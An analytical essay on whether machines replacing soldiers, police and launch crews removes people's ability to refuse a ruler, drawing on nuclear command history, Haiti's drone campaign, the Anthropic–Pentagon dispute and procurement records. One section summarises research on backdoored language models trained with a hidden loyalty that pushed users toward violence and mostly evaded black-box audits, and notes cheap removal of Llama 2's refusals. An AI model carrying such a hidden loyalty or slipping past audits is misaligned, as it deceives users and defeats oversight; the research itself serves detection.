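Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, is a Soviet system for retaliating after an attack has killed the leadership. It entered service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Soviet command systems, and from other veterans. In their accounts, the leadership switches it on during a crisis. Sensors then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, tremors and radiation, while the system checks whether it can still reach the General Staff.

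If Perimeter detects explosions and the General Staff doesn't answer, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They can fire command rockets, which fly across the country and radio launch orders to the missiles below. Detection and relay are automatic, and ordinary missile crews play no part. The only people involved are the leaders who switch the system on and the officers in the bunker, who could still refuse to launch. Designers considered a version without the officers, but the veterans say the leadership rejected it. Some Russian descriptions mention a fully automatic mode, which outsiders can't confirm. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service.

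Perimeter wouldn't help a ruler against protesters or his own generals, because it acts only after nuclear explosions. Its purpose was to convince the United States that a surprise attack on Moscow would not prevent retaliation. Yarynich thought this made the world safer, because leaders who were sure their side would retaliate would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning.

From the 1950s, American presidents gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons when they couldn't reach the president in time. Standing orders from 1957 to 1968 called for an automatic full response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. In October 1968, all the advisers at a meeting told President Johnson to revise these orders, and he did. The last known advance authority, which let the commander of North American air defence use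 small nuclear weapons, ended in 1992. Better warning and communications had made it easier for presidents to make the decision themselves.

Fear of a first strike therefore explains most nuclear automation better than fear of disobedient crews. The same equipment can guard against both, but a faster launch system is usually not a sign of tyranny.

### Promises of human control

The commitments that governments have made differ in what they cover.

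| Commitment | What stays with people | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision | Policy of the Biden administration, which a successor can replace |
| Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement without inspections |
| US defence act for 2025 | Human action in carrying out the president's decisions | Statement of policy in law |
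| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, 2023 | Launching, and choosing or engaging targets | Bill that lapsed in January 2025 |

The statement by Biden and Xi would allow a state to automate every launch crew, as long as one person still made the decision to use nuclear weapons. It guards against a machine starting a war, but it doesn't protect the ability of crews to refuse a ruler's order. The two American texts that mention carrying out the decision are more useful, though neither specifies how many people must be involved or whether they may refuse. Russia hasn't joined the statement, and no treaty in force in October 2026 requires a person anywhere in the launch chain.

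Most work on AI concerns the stages before the decision. In 2024 the head of Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, said that AI should help commanders handle information faster but must never make the decision. Software that sorts warning data or drafts strike plans would fit that rule but could still affect the outcome, since a president with under ten minutes to decide would be relying on facts and choosing among options that the software had prepared. The post most at risk is the one Petrov held. An officer may still hold it, but he will find it harder to call an alarm false if the software has already combined all the evidence he might have used to check it.

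### What outsiders can see

Crew numbers would be a poor warning sign. The United States has 450 silos for its land-based missiles, with five two-officer crews on duty for every 50 silos, so about 90 officers are underground at any time. Cutting them to 20 would barely change the Air Force's staffing figures, and a closed state wouldn't publish the cut. The number of command posts is easier to track, at least where satellite images show them closing while the missiles stay in service.

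Treaties help less since New START, the agreement between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. It limited missiles, bombers and warheads and provided for inspections, but it never covered launch software. Published doctrine can at least show whether a state plans to fire on warning or only after an explosion, and who takes over if the leader dies. Exercises can reveal a little more, such as missiles that launch without a local crew or command rockets that fly before a salvo. Satellites can also track mobile launchers, which is how the United States could follow Maksimov's withdrawal in 1991.

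The clearest sign of a domestic motive would be a change that fear of a first strike can't explain. Faster launches and spare command posts protect a country against an enemy. Moving the enabling codes from the General Staff to the ruler's bodyguard service, or taking away the defence minister's terminal, would do little against an enemy but would make it easier for the ruler to survive a coup attempt like the one in August 1991.

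## Who can still refuse once machines do the work

The main objection to treating automation as a warning sign is that a ruler who replaces his riot police with robots may still depend on other people who can refuse. Somebody has to build the robots, program them, sell them, keep them charged and, in most cases, tell them what to do. Any of these people could refuse, and engineers could build the AI itself to refuse.

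That is true of every machine now in use, but it doesn't show how much the ruler has gained, because there may be far fewer of these people than there were police, and he may be able to get around them.

| Who | How they could refuse | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Decline to fire, or miss on purpose | What does the machine do if they do nothing, and how many machines does each of them run? |
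| Maintainers | Leave machines broken or uncharged | How long would the machines keep working without them? |
| Programmers | Build in limits, or refuse to remove them | Who can change the software on every machine at once? |
| Suppliers | Withhold machines, updates or connections | Could the state buy from somebody else, or take over the company? |
| The AI | Decline the task | Who can retrain or replace it, and would anyone outside notice? |

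### Operators at a distance

In the early 1960s the American psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give increasingly severe electric shocks to a man who was really an actor and felt nothing. When the man was in another room, 65 per cent of the volunteers went on to the strongest shock. When he was in the same room, 40 per cent did, and when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate, 30 per cent did. Distance from the experimenter, by contrast, reduced obedience. When he gave his orders by telephone, only about 21 per cent went on to the strongest shock, and some volunteers gave weaker shocks than they reported.

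In Milgram's obedience experiments, volunteers refused more often when they were close to the victim or when the experimenter was out of the room. The groups were small, about 40 people each, and some volunteers doubted that the shocks were real. But if the pattern holds for enforcement, refusal is less likely in a control room, where the operator is far from the victim and his commander can stand behind him and watch the same screen. A border guard on a night patrol is close to the people he is ordered to stop and far from his commander.

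Studies of drone crews have measured distress rather than refusal. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reports that 4.3 per cent of the 1,084 operators surveyed had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. That is below the 10 to 18 per cent the paper cites for troops returning from deployment, but it means that killing on a screen affects some people. Nobody has published a figure for how often drone crews refuse orders.

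Some people who work at a distance do refuse. In 2003, 27 Israeli pilots said they would not take part in air strikes on Palestinian towns. In 2014, 43 veterans and reservists of Israel's electronic intelligence unit refused to help spy on Palestinians. In both cases the operations continued without them.

Remote control alone doesn't always reduce the number of people needed, but software that flies the machines can. In 2011 the US Air Force needed about 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. In a 2021 exercise for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one person directed 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. If one person could run 50 riot robots, 40 operators could run 2,000. If eight of the 40 refused, the other 32 could still run all 2,000 robots by handling 62 or 63 each.

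### Foreign drone pilots in Haiti

Since 1 March 2025, Haiti's government has used explosive drones against the gangs that control much of the country. Nearly 200 foreigners work on the campaign alongside some Haitian police, according to Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026). The foreigners work for Vectus Global, a company run by the former American commando Erik Prince. One of the newspaper's sources said the foreigners keep off the streets and spend most of their time in a closed hotel in the capital, Port-au-Prince.

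Like foreign palace guards, these pilots have few local ties, but they see their victims through goggles that show the view from the drone until it explodes. A pilot could miss on purpose and blame the wind or the radio link, so shirking is easier than with many other weapons. It is not publicly known whether any of them has refused or shirked.

Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 drone operations in Haiti up to 21 January 2026, according to a report quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026). The dead included 43 adult civilians and 17 children, according to Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians* (2026). IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that attacks rose from 29 between August and October 2025 to 57 between November and late January, and that the deadliest strike killed 57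 people. Relatives and gang members told Il Post that hundreds of civilians had died.

The *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) from BINUH, the UN office in the country, allows a comparison with human forces. Security operations against gangs killed 1,149 people between January and March 2026. Ground operations killed 626 of them, which leaves 523 killed in operations with drones and contractors.

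| January to March 2026 | Killed or injured | Of these, people without gang ties |
|---|---|---|
| Ground operations | 930 | 319 (34%) |
| Drone operations | 673 | 69 (10%) |

On these figures, the drones were less likely than the police to hit bystanders. But it is hard to check who belonged to a gang after an explosion in a gang-controlled district, and BINUH knew of no official investigation into the deaths. In the following quarter, BINUH counted fewer bystanders among the drone casualties, nine in all, six of them children. Il Post attributes a recent slowdown in strikes to the gangs leaving the central districts where drones hit them most often.

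The government still relies on its police, even with the contractors. Gang members have been returning to districts such as Bel Air and La Saline, according to Radio Télévision Caraibes' *Plus de 1 100 morts en Haïti en trois mois, selon l'ONU*. A clergyman told Il Post that there are too few soldiers and police to hold the areas they take.

Haiti is weak evidence of an attempt at irreversible rule, because the government hired the contractors when it was losing its capital to armed gangs. Who controls the drones is more worrying. The task force operates outside the oversight of the national police, according to The Republic, so a prime minister who wanted to use it against protesters might not need a police chief's agreement. He might need Washington's, because the US State Department has licensed Vectus to do this work, according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights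 group says*, and could presumably withdraw the licence.

### Maintainers and engineers

Maintainers can stop an entire force by refusing to work, but only slowly. In January 2021, the American command advising Afghanistan's air force judged that without foreign contractors, none of the Afghan aircraft could stay effective in combat for more than a few months. A ruler facing an uprising may need his machines for only a few weeks, and he can stockpile batteries and spare parts beforehand.

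A supplier who controls a connection can act much faster. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. His decision alone was enough, but he was refusing an army at war, not a ruler who could arrest him.

Engineers have shown that a small minority can change what a company does. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which uses AI to pick out objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the software. In 2018 about 4,000 of Google's more than 80,000 employees signed a protest letter, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The protest probably succeeded because skilled engineers are hard to replace. But Project Maven continued with other suppliers, including the software company Palantir,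 and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company's refusal met a much harsher response in 2026. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked the AI company Anthropic that February to remove restrictions on using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Claude was already running in classified military systems. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

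TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon wanted the models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, but the Pentagon's spokesman said at the time that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that worked without human involvement. He also said that a company should not dictate how the military makes decisions.

On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using the company's products. The courts have split over this:

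- **California.** In August a federal judge struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge found that the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.
- **Washington.** On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It found that the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and not to its public statements, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

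In the Washington ruling, the court treated a machine's refusal as a security risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and might send updates.

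The Pentagon's fear is serious, because an army can't plan around software that may stop in the middle of a battle. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide how a country defends itself. But the court did not require ill intent by the supplier, so the same reasoning would cover a model that refused to help with an unlawful order.

The designation remained in force in late November 2026. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

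Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars, but refusing didn't ruin the company, which investors valued at more than a trillion dollars when it went public in November. The Pentagon also still had access to AI. At the end of February, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for classified military networks, with limits it described as similar to Anthropic's. If the Pentagon objected to those limits, it could look for another supplier.

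Forethought proposes that governments buy military AI from several providers. This would make it harder for one company or official to control enough machines for a coup, but it would also make it easier to get around any one provider's refusal.

### Machines that refuse

Engineers could also try to build refusal into the AI. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to refuse seriously illegal actions even when the people they work for order them. They are especially concerned about governments, because an AI agent can't be punished for carrying out an illegal order the way a soldier or official can. Forethought wants developers to adopt rules requiring their systems to follow the law, not help with coups, and refuse to build secret loyalties into other systems.

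Some developers have published principles of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, asks the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Its stated reason is that power grabs have needed many people's cooperation. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general models and not necessarily those it trains for specialised uses, so it may not apply to the versions a government would use for enforcement.

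Requiring AI to follow the law protects people only as far as the law does. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Filan that current American law might allow robots that simply follow the president's instructions. A ruler who controls parliament can also change the law before giving the order. And an AI may have as little information about whether an order is legal as a missile crew does.

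Refusal also protects better against repression than against coups. A ruler who wants to clear protesters from a square would fail if his machines did nothing, but a coup may succeed if most of the armed forces stay out of the way. Davidson argues that if 10 per cent of military robots were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the plotter could win.

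The simplest objection to all such proposals is that whoever owns a model can retrain or replace it. In 2023 researchers removed almost all refusals from Meta's Llama 2, a model anyone could download, with less than $200 of extra training. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards, but expects some, such as terms of service that the supplier enforces technically, to be harder for one person to remove.

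An owner could also leave the published rules in place and add a secret loyalty, which is hidden training that makes a model serve one person while appearing to work normally. To see whether testers could find one, Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small language models of three sizes to favour a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that could help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. They did so in about 70 per cent of such conversations, and in at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

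Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning the models, with 30 answers for each combination of method, model and prior knowledge. Testers who didn't know whom the model served found nothing, even when they knew what triggered its loyalty. When they knew which politician it served, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 per cent of answers from the three main models. At a rate of 10 per cent, a tester would have about a 96 per cent chance of catching it at least once in 30 answers. But mixing the hidden examples with more ordinary training data cut the rate to between 0 and 3 per cent.

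Outsiders testing a state's robots would suspect loyalty to the ruler first, so secrecy would protect the ruler less than it would protect an unsuspected engineer or general. In the experiment, checking the training data worked better than questioning the model, but a closed state is unlikely to hand over its data. The experiment used small text models and did not examine their inner workings, so it can't settle whether testers could find a secret loyalty in a military robot.

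### Which refusals would stop a ruler

Operators' refusal is the most useful kind when a machine does nothing without them, because they see the order and its target. But there are few operators, so a ruler can hand-pick 40 people or hire them abroad. If the machines act unless somebody stops them, the operators have almost no real power.

Maintainers may number in the hundreds, which makes them harder to hand-pick. The machines eventually fail without them, but their refusal matters only in a crisis that lasts months. They also have less reason to refuse, because their work looks the same whether the robots will guard a warehouse or fire on a crowd.

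Suppliers and programmers usually have to decide whether to refuse before anyone has given an unlawful order. They refuse a possible use, as Anthropic did, so the state has time to find someone else. A handful of executives can make this decision, or a few thousand engineers can force it on them. Their refusal would stop a ruler only if he had no other source and could not seize the company. These conditions are most likely to hold when the company is abroad and the machines need a connection to it to work. A ruler supplied by a state arms company, such as China's NORINCO, would face neither obstacle.

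When an AI refuses an order, no person makes that decision at the moment of the order, and the refusal depends on the people who control the AI's training. If one official can approve new software for every robot, the AI can refuse in name only. If a change needs the consent of a court, a parliament and an independent supplier, the ruler would have to win over people in all three, which could be harder than finding 40 willing operators.

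## Reading procurement records

Many governments publish notices of what they buy, and these sometimes show how many machines a force has ordered for enforcement work, at what price and with what attachments. Most researchers who have used such records were counting surveillance equipment, so the method needs some changes before it can help show whether machines are replacing officers.

### Finding the buyers and the portals

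The first step is to list the agencies that buy equipment for each enforcement role. The buyer is often a better guide to a machine's use than the product description, since the same robot dog can inspect a power station or patrol a prison. In China, a city's riot squads get their equipment through the local police, the public security bureau (公安局). Border guards come under the National Immigration Administration, and in May 2026 one of its standing forces was seeking quotes for computer network equipment through the central government's purchasing centre. An American list would include Customs and Border Protection and the Federal Bureau of Prisons. Palace guards and nuclear forces buy much less in public, so this method is weakest for them.

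China's Ministry of Finance runs a national site, the Chinese Government Procurement Network. It has a separate page for each stage of a purchase, from the first notice to the winning bid, according to ChinaFile, an online magazine about China that used the site for its investigation *State of Surveillance*. Provinces and cities also post notices on their own portals, and the army publishes its notices separately.

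In the United States, SAM.gov publishes federal agencies' notices of planned and awarded contracts, and USAspending records what the agencies have committed and paid. City and state police buy through their own governments, so most of their purchases appear on neither site. The EU's Tenders Electronic Daily (TED) publishes notices of contracts above a minimum value from all member states. Each notice has a standard product code, so an observer can search for drones in every country without knowing the languages.

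When a state publishes no procurement records, an observer can look for information about the sellers' deals instead. In *AI-tocracy*, a study of facial-recognition purchases in China, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) traced 176 export deals by Chinese companies through press releases, news reports and an existing bibliography of surveillance sales.

### Searching, cleaning and counting

ChinaFile kept a notice only if it contained a surveillance term and named a relevant agency as the buyer. An observer looking for enforcement machines can use the same rule with different terms, such as 无人机 (drone), 机器人 (robot), 机器狗 (robot dog) and 防暴 (riot control). *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists hundreds of reusable Chinese keywords, including the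 terms for "swarm" and "human in the loop".

Searches for single terms return many irrelevant notices. A search for "drone" would find an 866,000-yuan contract from the Changzhou police (常州市公安局, 2024), but the equipment detects and jams drones. The term for riot control sounds the same as 防爆, which means explosion protection and appears in tenders for factory robots. ChinaFile had trouble with 平安, which is part of the name of the Safe Cities surveillance programme but also means "peaceful" and occurs in many place names.

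Searches can also miss relevant purchases. In July 2025 the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives awarded a contract worth about $1.85 million for legged robots. GovContractFinder's *ATF Man-Portable Robot Program Quadruped (Legged) Robots* (2025) lists the contract under engineering services, so a search limited to equipment would miss it.

Next the observer has to remove duplicates, because one purchase can produce an announcement, a correction and an award. Of ChinaFile's 76,375 notices, only 22,061 were awards, and a few of those may be duplicates too. The Beijing police's *2026年度被装购置项目* (2026), a project to buy uniforms, has at least three tender files with the same title and numbers that differ only at the end, such as 1B and 1E. The observer should add the files together if they are separate lots, but count them once if they are repeated attempts at the same purchase.

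The observer then sorts the remaining purchases by the machine's role and by who controls it. The buyer and the place of delivery usually show the role. Sorting by control takes at least three groups: machines that only watch, remote-controlled machines that can use force, and AI-directed ones that can use force. McFaul and colleagues classified their notices with keywords and separately with a language model, and a person decided whenever the two disagreed. This method would also work for enforcement machines, but the observer would have to read the full specifications, since notice titles seldom mention who controls a machine.

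Finally, the totals need to be adjusted for scale. Beraja and colleagues use contracts per head of population. For riot police, machines per officer is more useful, because 200 robots would matter far more in a force of 1,000 than in one of 50,000. Machines per kilometre makes more sense for a border, and machines per prisoner for a prison.

Many forces don't publish staff numbers, but their clothing orders give a rough idea. In July 2026 the Guangxi police (广西壮族自治区公安厅, 2026) signed a contract for 35,183 front-line summer uniforms. Guangxi has about 50 million people, so if each officer got one uniform, the region would have one front-line officer for every 1,400 people. But an officer may get more than one. The uniforms were of a 2025 pattern, which suggests that the whole force was getting new uniforms at once, so a smaller order the following year wouldn't mean that officers had left.

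### What researchers have counted

The largest studies of procurement records cover Chinese surveillance. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* reports that notices for surveillance equipment and services grew by nearly 1,900 per cent between 2010 and 2019, though some of this may reflect officials posting more purchases online. Qian, Xiao and colleagues (2022) analysed more than 100,000 bidding documents for *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China’s Expanding Surveillance State* and found that phone-tracking devices had spread everywhere. Neither study counted machines that use force.

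Beraja and colleagues matched government contracts to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition companies and compared them with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news reports recorded between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit between a province and a county) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The estimate was 0.35 to 0.38 when they used only the unrest that local weather helped to predict, which is less likely to share a cause with the purchases.

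They also found that weather that favoured unrest produced less of it in places that had already bought more facial recognition for the police. Buying one standard deviation more reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, or by half where police had also bought cameras. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by banks, schools and hospitals had this effect. In the simplest version of the test, the one-quarter reduction is only marginally distinguishable from chance, and the unrest data depend on what the press reported under censorship.

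*AI-tocracy* also measures police hiring, which makes it the most relevant of these studies to the replacement of officers. Hiring was significantly lower a year after a police department bought facial-recognition AI, and a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. The finding covers only recruits, so the total number of officers may still have grown. A department might also have bought the software because it already expected to recruit less. But if the software did cause these changes, it can move police off the street and into offices without making arrests itself. Officers there are farther from the people they control and closer to their superiors.

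The CSET studies cover the army. McFaul and colleagues found that the companies with the most contracts were state-owned, among them NORINCO, which makes the humanoid riot robot Fuxi. Yet nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts did not report state ownership. Private firms also lead in selling the army tools based on the Chinese AI model DeepSeek, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. If a private firm refused to supply the army, the army would probably find another supplier for most things, because 1,560 organisations won at least one of the contracts that CSET found.

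The contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that listed a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which is roughly the price of three of the patrol robots that Hong Kong tried in a prison. Notices for May to December rose 20 per cent, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, although the CSET study gives the rise as 16 per cent. Whole years can't be compared because a set of contracts from early 2023 is missing.

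In *China’s Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined the army's requests for proposals, which give more detail than award notices. They left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later study and found none for major weapons systems. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Another was for over 1,000 cameras and more than 250 drones for base security, and some were for robot dogs to observe and patrol.

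Probasco and colleagues also found requests for tools that search phones and track what people post online. They think the army may want to use some of these tools on its own soldiers. Such tools would make it riskier for soldiers to plan a refusal, even though they wouldn't replace any soldiers.

| Study | Records | Subject | Bearing on the replacement of officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaFile | 76,375 notices, 2004–2020 | Surveillance of public places | Indirect |
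| Qian and colleagues | Over 100,000 bidding documents | Collection of data on citizens | Indirect |
| Beraja and colleagues | 2,997,105 contracts, 2013–2019, of which 28,023 were for police and security AI | Facial recognition and unrest | Direct but limited: fewer police recruits, more of them at desks |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 awards, 2023–2024 | The army's AI suppliers | Slight: who could supply machines |
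| Probasco and colleagues | Over 9,000 requests, 2023–2024 | Command, sensing and surveillance | Slight: control of many machines at once |

None of these studies counts machines that block, disperse or seize people, so an observer who wants those figures has to collect them himself.

### Two police purchases

The Zhengzhou police (郑州市公安局, 2026) published an itemised quotation for drones in March 2026. Its first four lines total 426,140 yuan, or about $60,000.

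| Item | Quantity | Price each (yuan) | Total (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Matrice 400 drone, with a year's insurance | 2 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Battery | 6 | 8,640 | 51,840 |
| Zenmuse P1 camera | 1 | 49,300 | 49,300 |
| Zenmuse H30T reconnaissance camera | 2 | 82,500 | 165,000 |

The cameras cost more than the aircraft, so these drones are mainly for watching. A Matrice 400 can fly for up to 59 minutes in still air on one battery, so six batteries give almost six hours of flight without recharging. That is enough to keep one drone over a crowd for an afternoon.

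None of the four lines is a weapon or a launcher, so they contain nothing about who would order the use of force. Whoever receives the pictures would have to send officers. But the drone can carry 6 kilograms and the reconnaissance camera weighs less than one, so it could also carry a device that drops tear gas. An observer should count this purchase as surveillance, then watch for the same buyer ordering launchers later, since that order might be too small to attract attention.

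For comparison, the Shanghai police issued a tender in June 2026 for 13 kinds of riot gear, with a budget of 1,949,930 yuan (about $280,000). The list included 624 shields, 282 long batons, 245 helmets and 890 forked poles, with nearly half of the poles meant for pinning a person by the waist or feet. Officers have to wear or hold almost everything on the list, so one of China's richest cities was still equipping people to block crowds and seize their members by hand.

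One tender doesn't show what else Shanghai bought that year. Over time, though, orders for shields and poles could be as informative as orders for robots. The warranty requires the equipment to last at least three years, so an observer would need to compare longer periods than that. If a city bought riot robots twice and stopped replacing its shields, with no cut in its budget, the robots would probably be taking over officers' work.

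### The lines that matter most

The number of operator consoles indicates how many people must obey orders for the machines to be used. If a force buys 50 riot robots with one handset each, keeping them all working around the clock takes about 250 operators, at five people per post. With two consoles that can each run 25 robots, it takes ten. A tender may leave out the consoles because the force already has some, so observers should also look for software that controls several machines at once.

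A weapon mount in the specification distinguishes a machine that can use force from one that only watches. The specification may also describe how the weapon fires, for example only after an operator confirms the target. This is good evidence about the design but weaker evidence about practice. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems for surveillance, policing and military targeting in countries from the United States to China, and found that people could nullify human oversight by failing to follow the rules. For example, an operator can satisfy the specification but provide no check by confirming every target the software proposes.

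Orders for maintenance and spare parts suggest that a force is using its machines. A force that bought robots for display has little need for new tracks and batteries a year later. The contract may also show who does the repairs. If the supplier's technicians do them, the ruler depends on people outside the force. Training police mechanics under the contract reduces that dependence.

The number of training places helps to confirm the number of operators. A force that buys 50 robots and trains 12 people has probably not planned for an operator per robot. In September 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was planning to spend $1 million to $2 million on robot dogs, and the listing gave an army base in Georgia as the place of performance, according to The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026). Officers might train at the base, or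 the supplier might only deliver there, so the location alone doesn't show how the agency would use the dogs.

Repeat orders are the best of the five kinds of evidence, because a buyer who places a larger second order has usually found that the machines work. A first order may be a trial, or a way for a police chief to impress his superiors.

### What the records leave out

Even published notices can omit quantities. In 2024 the Yinchuan police budgeted 2.9 million yuan to equip a heavy riot squad, and the summary gives the quantity as "one batch". An observer can sometimes estimate the quantity from the price. Boston Dynamics charged about $75,000 for a basic robot dog in 2020, so the American immigration agency's $1 million to $2 million would buy 13 to 26 at that price, and fewer with arms, sensors and training. A notice may also cover only part of a purchase. The title of a Beijing police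 tender for technical equipment (2026) limits it to items in the central purchasing catalogue, so the police may have bought other equipment elsewhere.

"Smart city" budgets can pay for police systems that never appear under the police's name. Beraja and colleagues count smart city offices as security buyers, which captures this spending but may also include ordinary traffic systems. ChinaFile left out agencies whose main job isn't monitoring people, so its figures omit those agencies' purchases. An observer could count both ways and treat the two totals as a range.

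Suppliers exaggerate what their machines do. At a police equipment fair in Beijing in May 2025, a state-owned company showed a "riot control" robot dog beside one for patrols, according to Global Times' *China International Exhibition on Police Equipment kicks off in Beijing* (2025). The functions the company described were following a route set by officers, stepping around obstacles, asking onlookers to move and alerting a command centre if somebody kicked the robot, so that officers could give a warning over the intercom. These functions would not control a riot. In China, companies manage the bidding for local governments and prepare the supporting documents, so a supplier's wording can easily end up in an official specification.

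A contract award doesn't prove delivery, and a delivered machine may not work. ChinaFile's main report found that Chinese agencies had only partly coordinated the systems they bought, and that how well the systems worked was uncertain. Some local portals post a report when the buyer accepts the goods, which is better evidence than an award, but corrupt officials can sign for robots that never arrived.

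Notices also disappear. Only 176 of ChinaFile's 76,375 notices came from Xinjiang, although the authorities there were rapidly building up surveillance. ChinaFile thinks officials probably deleted some after journalists wrote about them. The army's requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online either. Police in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhengzhou were still publishing tenders in 2026, so the records have thinned unevenly. Observers should save a copy of every notice when it appears.

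A researcher can distinguish deleted or unpublished notices from a real fall in purchases by comparing the number of surveillance notices with the total for all government buyers. When surveillance notices fell at the end of 2019, so did all the others, which ChinaFile attributed partly to the pandemic. If police notices fell while those for schools and hospitals kept coming, officials would probably be deleting or withholding the police notices.

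Secret purchases are the most serious gap in procurement records, because the largest orders may be the most likely to be secret. McFaul and colleagues point out that a company that does well on a public military contract can later win contracts that are open only to invited firms or never published. So a force might buy ten armed robots openly as a trial and then 2,000 in secret. If the records show no further purchases after a public trial, the force may have given up on the robots or may have bought many more. An observer would then have to look for the people who operate the robots, since even a secret fleet needs units, training and rules.

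## Reading doctrine, law and force structure

A police force can buy 50 riot robots and leave them in a warehouse. If it also rewrites its manual, retrains its officers and closes a riot squad, it needs the robots to work. Purchases therefore show only that a state is interested in machines, until changes in its rules and staffing show that it relies on them. The Pentagon applies a similar test to itself. Under a September 2026 memo by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, delivery of a counter-drone system doesn't count as a success until operators have the permissions and training to use it, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

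Forces usually come to rely on machines in the following order, because each stage is harder to reverse than the one before.

| Stage | What the force commits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Nothing | Du Bo's study of machines putting down a crowd |
| Trial | A few machines, which it can return | Hangzhou's 15 traffic robots |
| Manual | A written answer to who decides and who is responsible | US targeting doctrine, revised in 2026 |
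| Training | Officers' time | Chinese armed police practising with attack drones |
| Unit | Posts, a budget and a commander whose career depends on the machines | The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command |
| Staff cuts | Its ability to go back | No clear case; Hong Kong's cut of 179 prison posts comes closest |

Several of these examples come from armies preparing for foreign wars, so they illustrate the stages but aren't evidence about riot police.

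War can change the order of the stages. Ukraine's drone-management software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers, and it grew as front-line units needed more from it, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In peacetime, a force can stall at any stage. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) counts eight bottlenecks that the Pentagon must get through to carry out its AI plans. A state may also keep its manuals secret, so outsiders might see nothing between the trial and the new unit.

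### How much weight a text deserves

How much weight a text deserves depends on who has to obey it and who can change it. Du Bo's study comes from the People's Armed Police's own university, so it is a better guide to the force's thinking than an article by civilians would be, but it is a journal article and no commander has to adopt it. It would deserve more weight if its four phases appeared in a training syllabus or a procurement tender.

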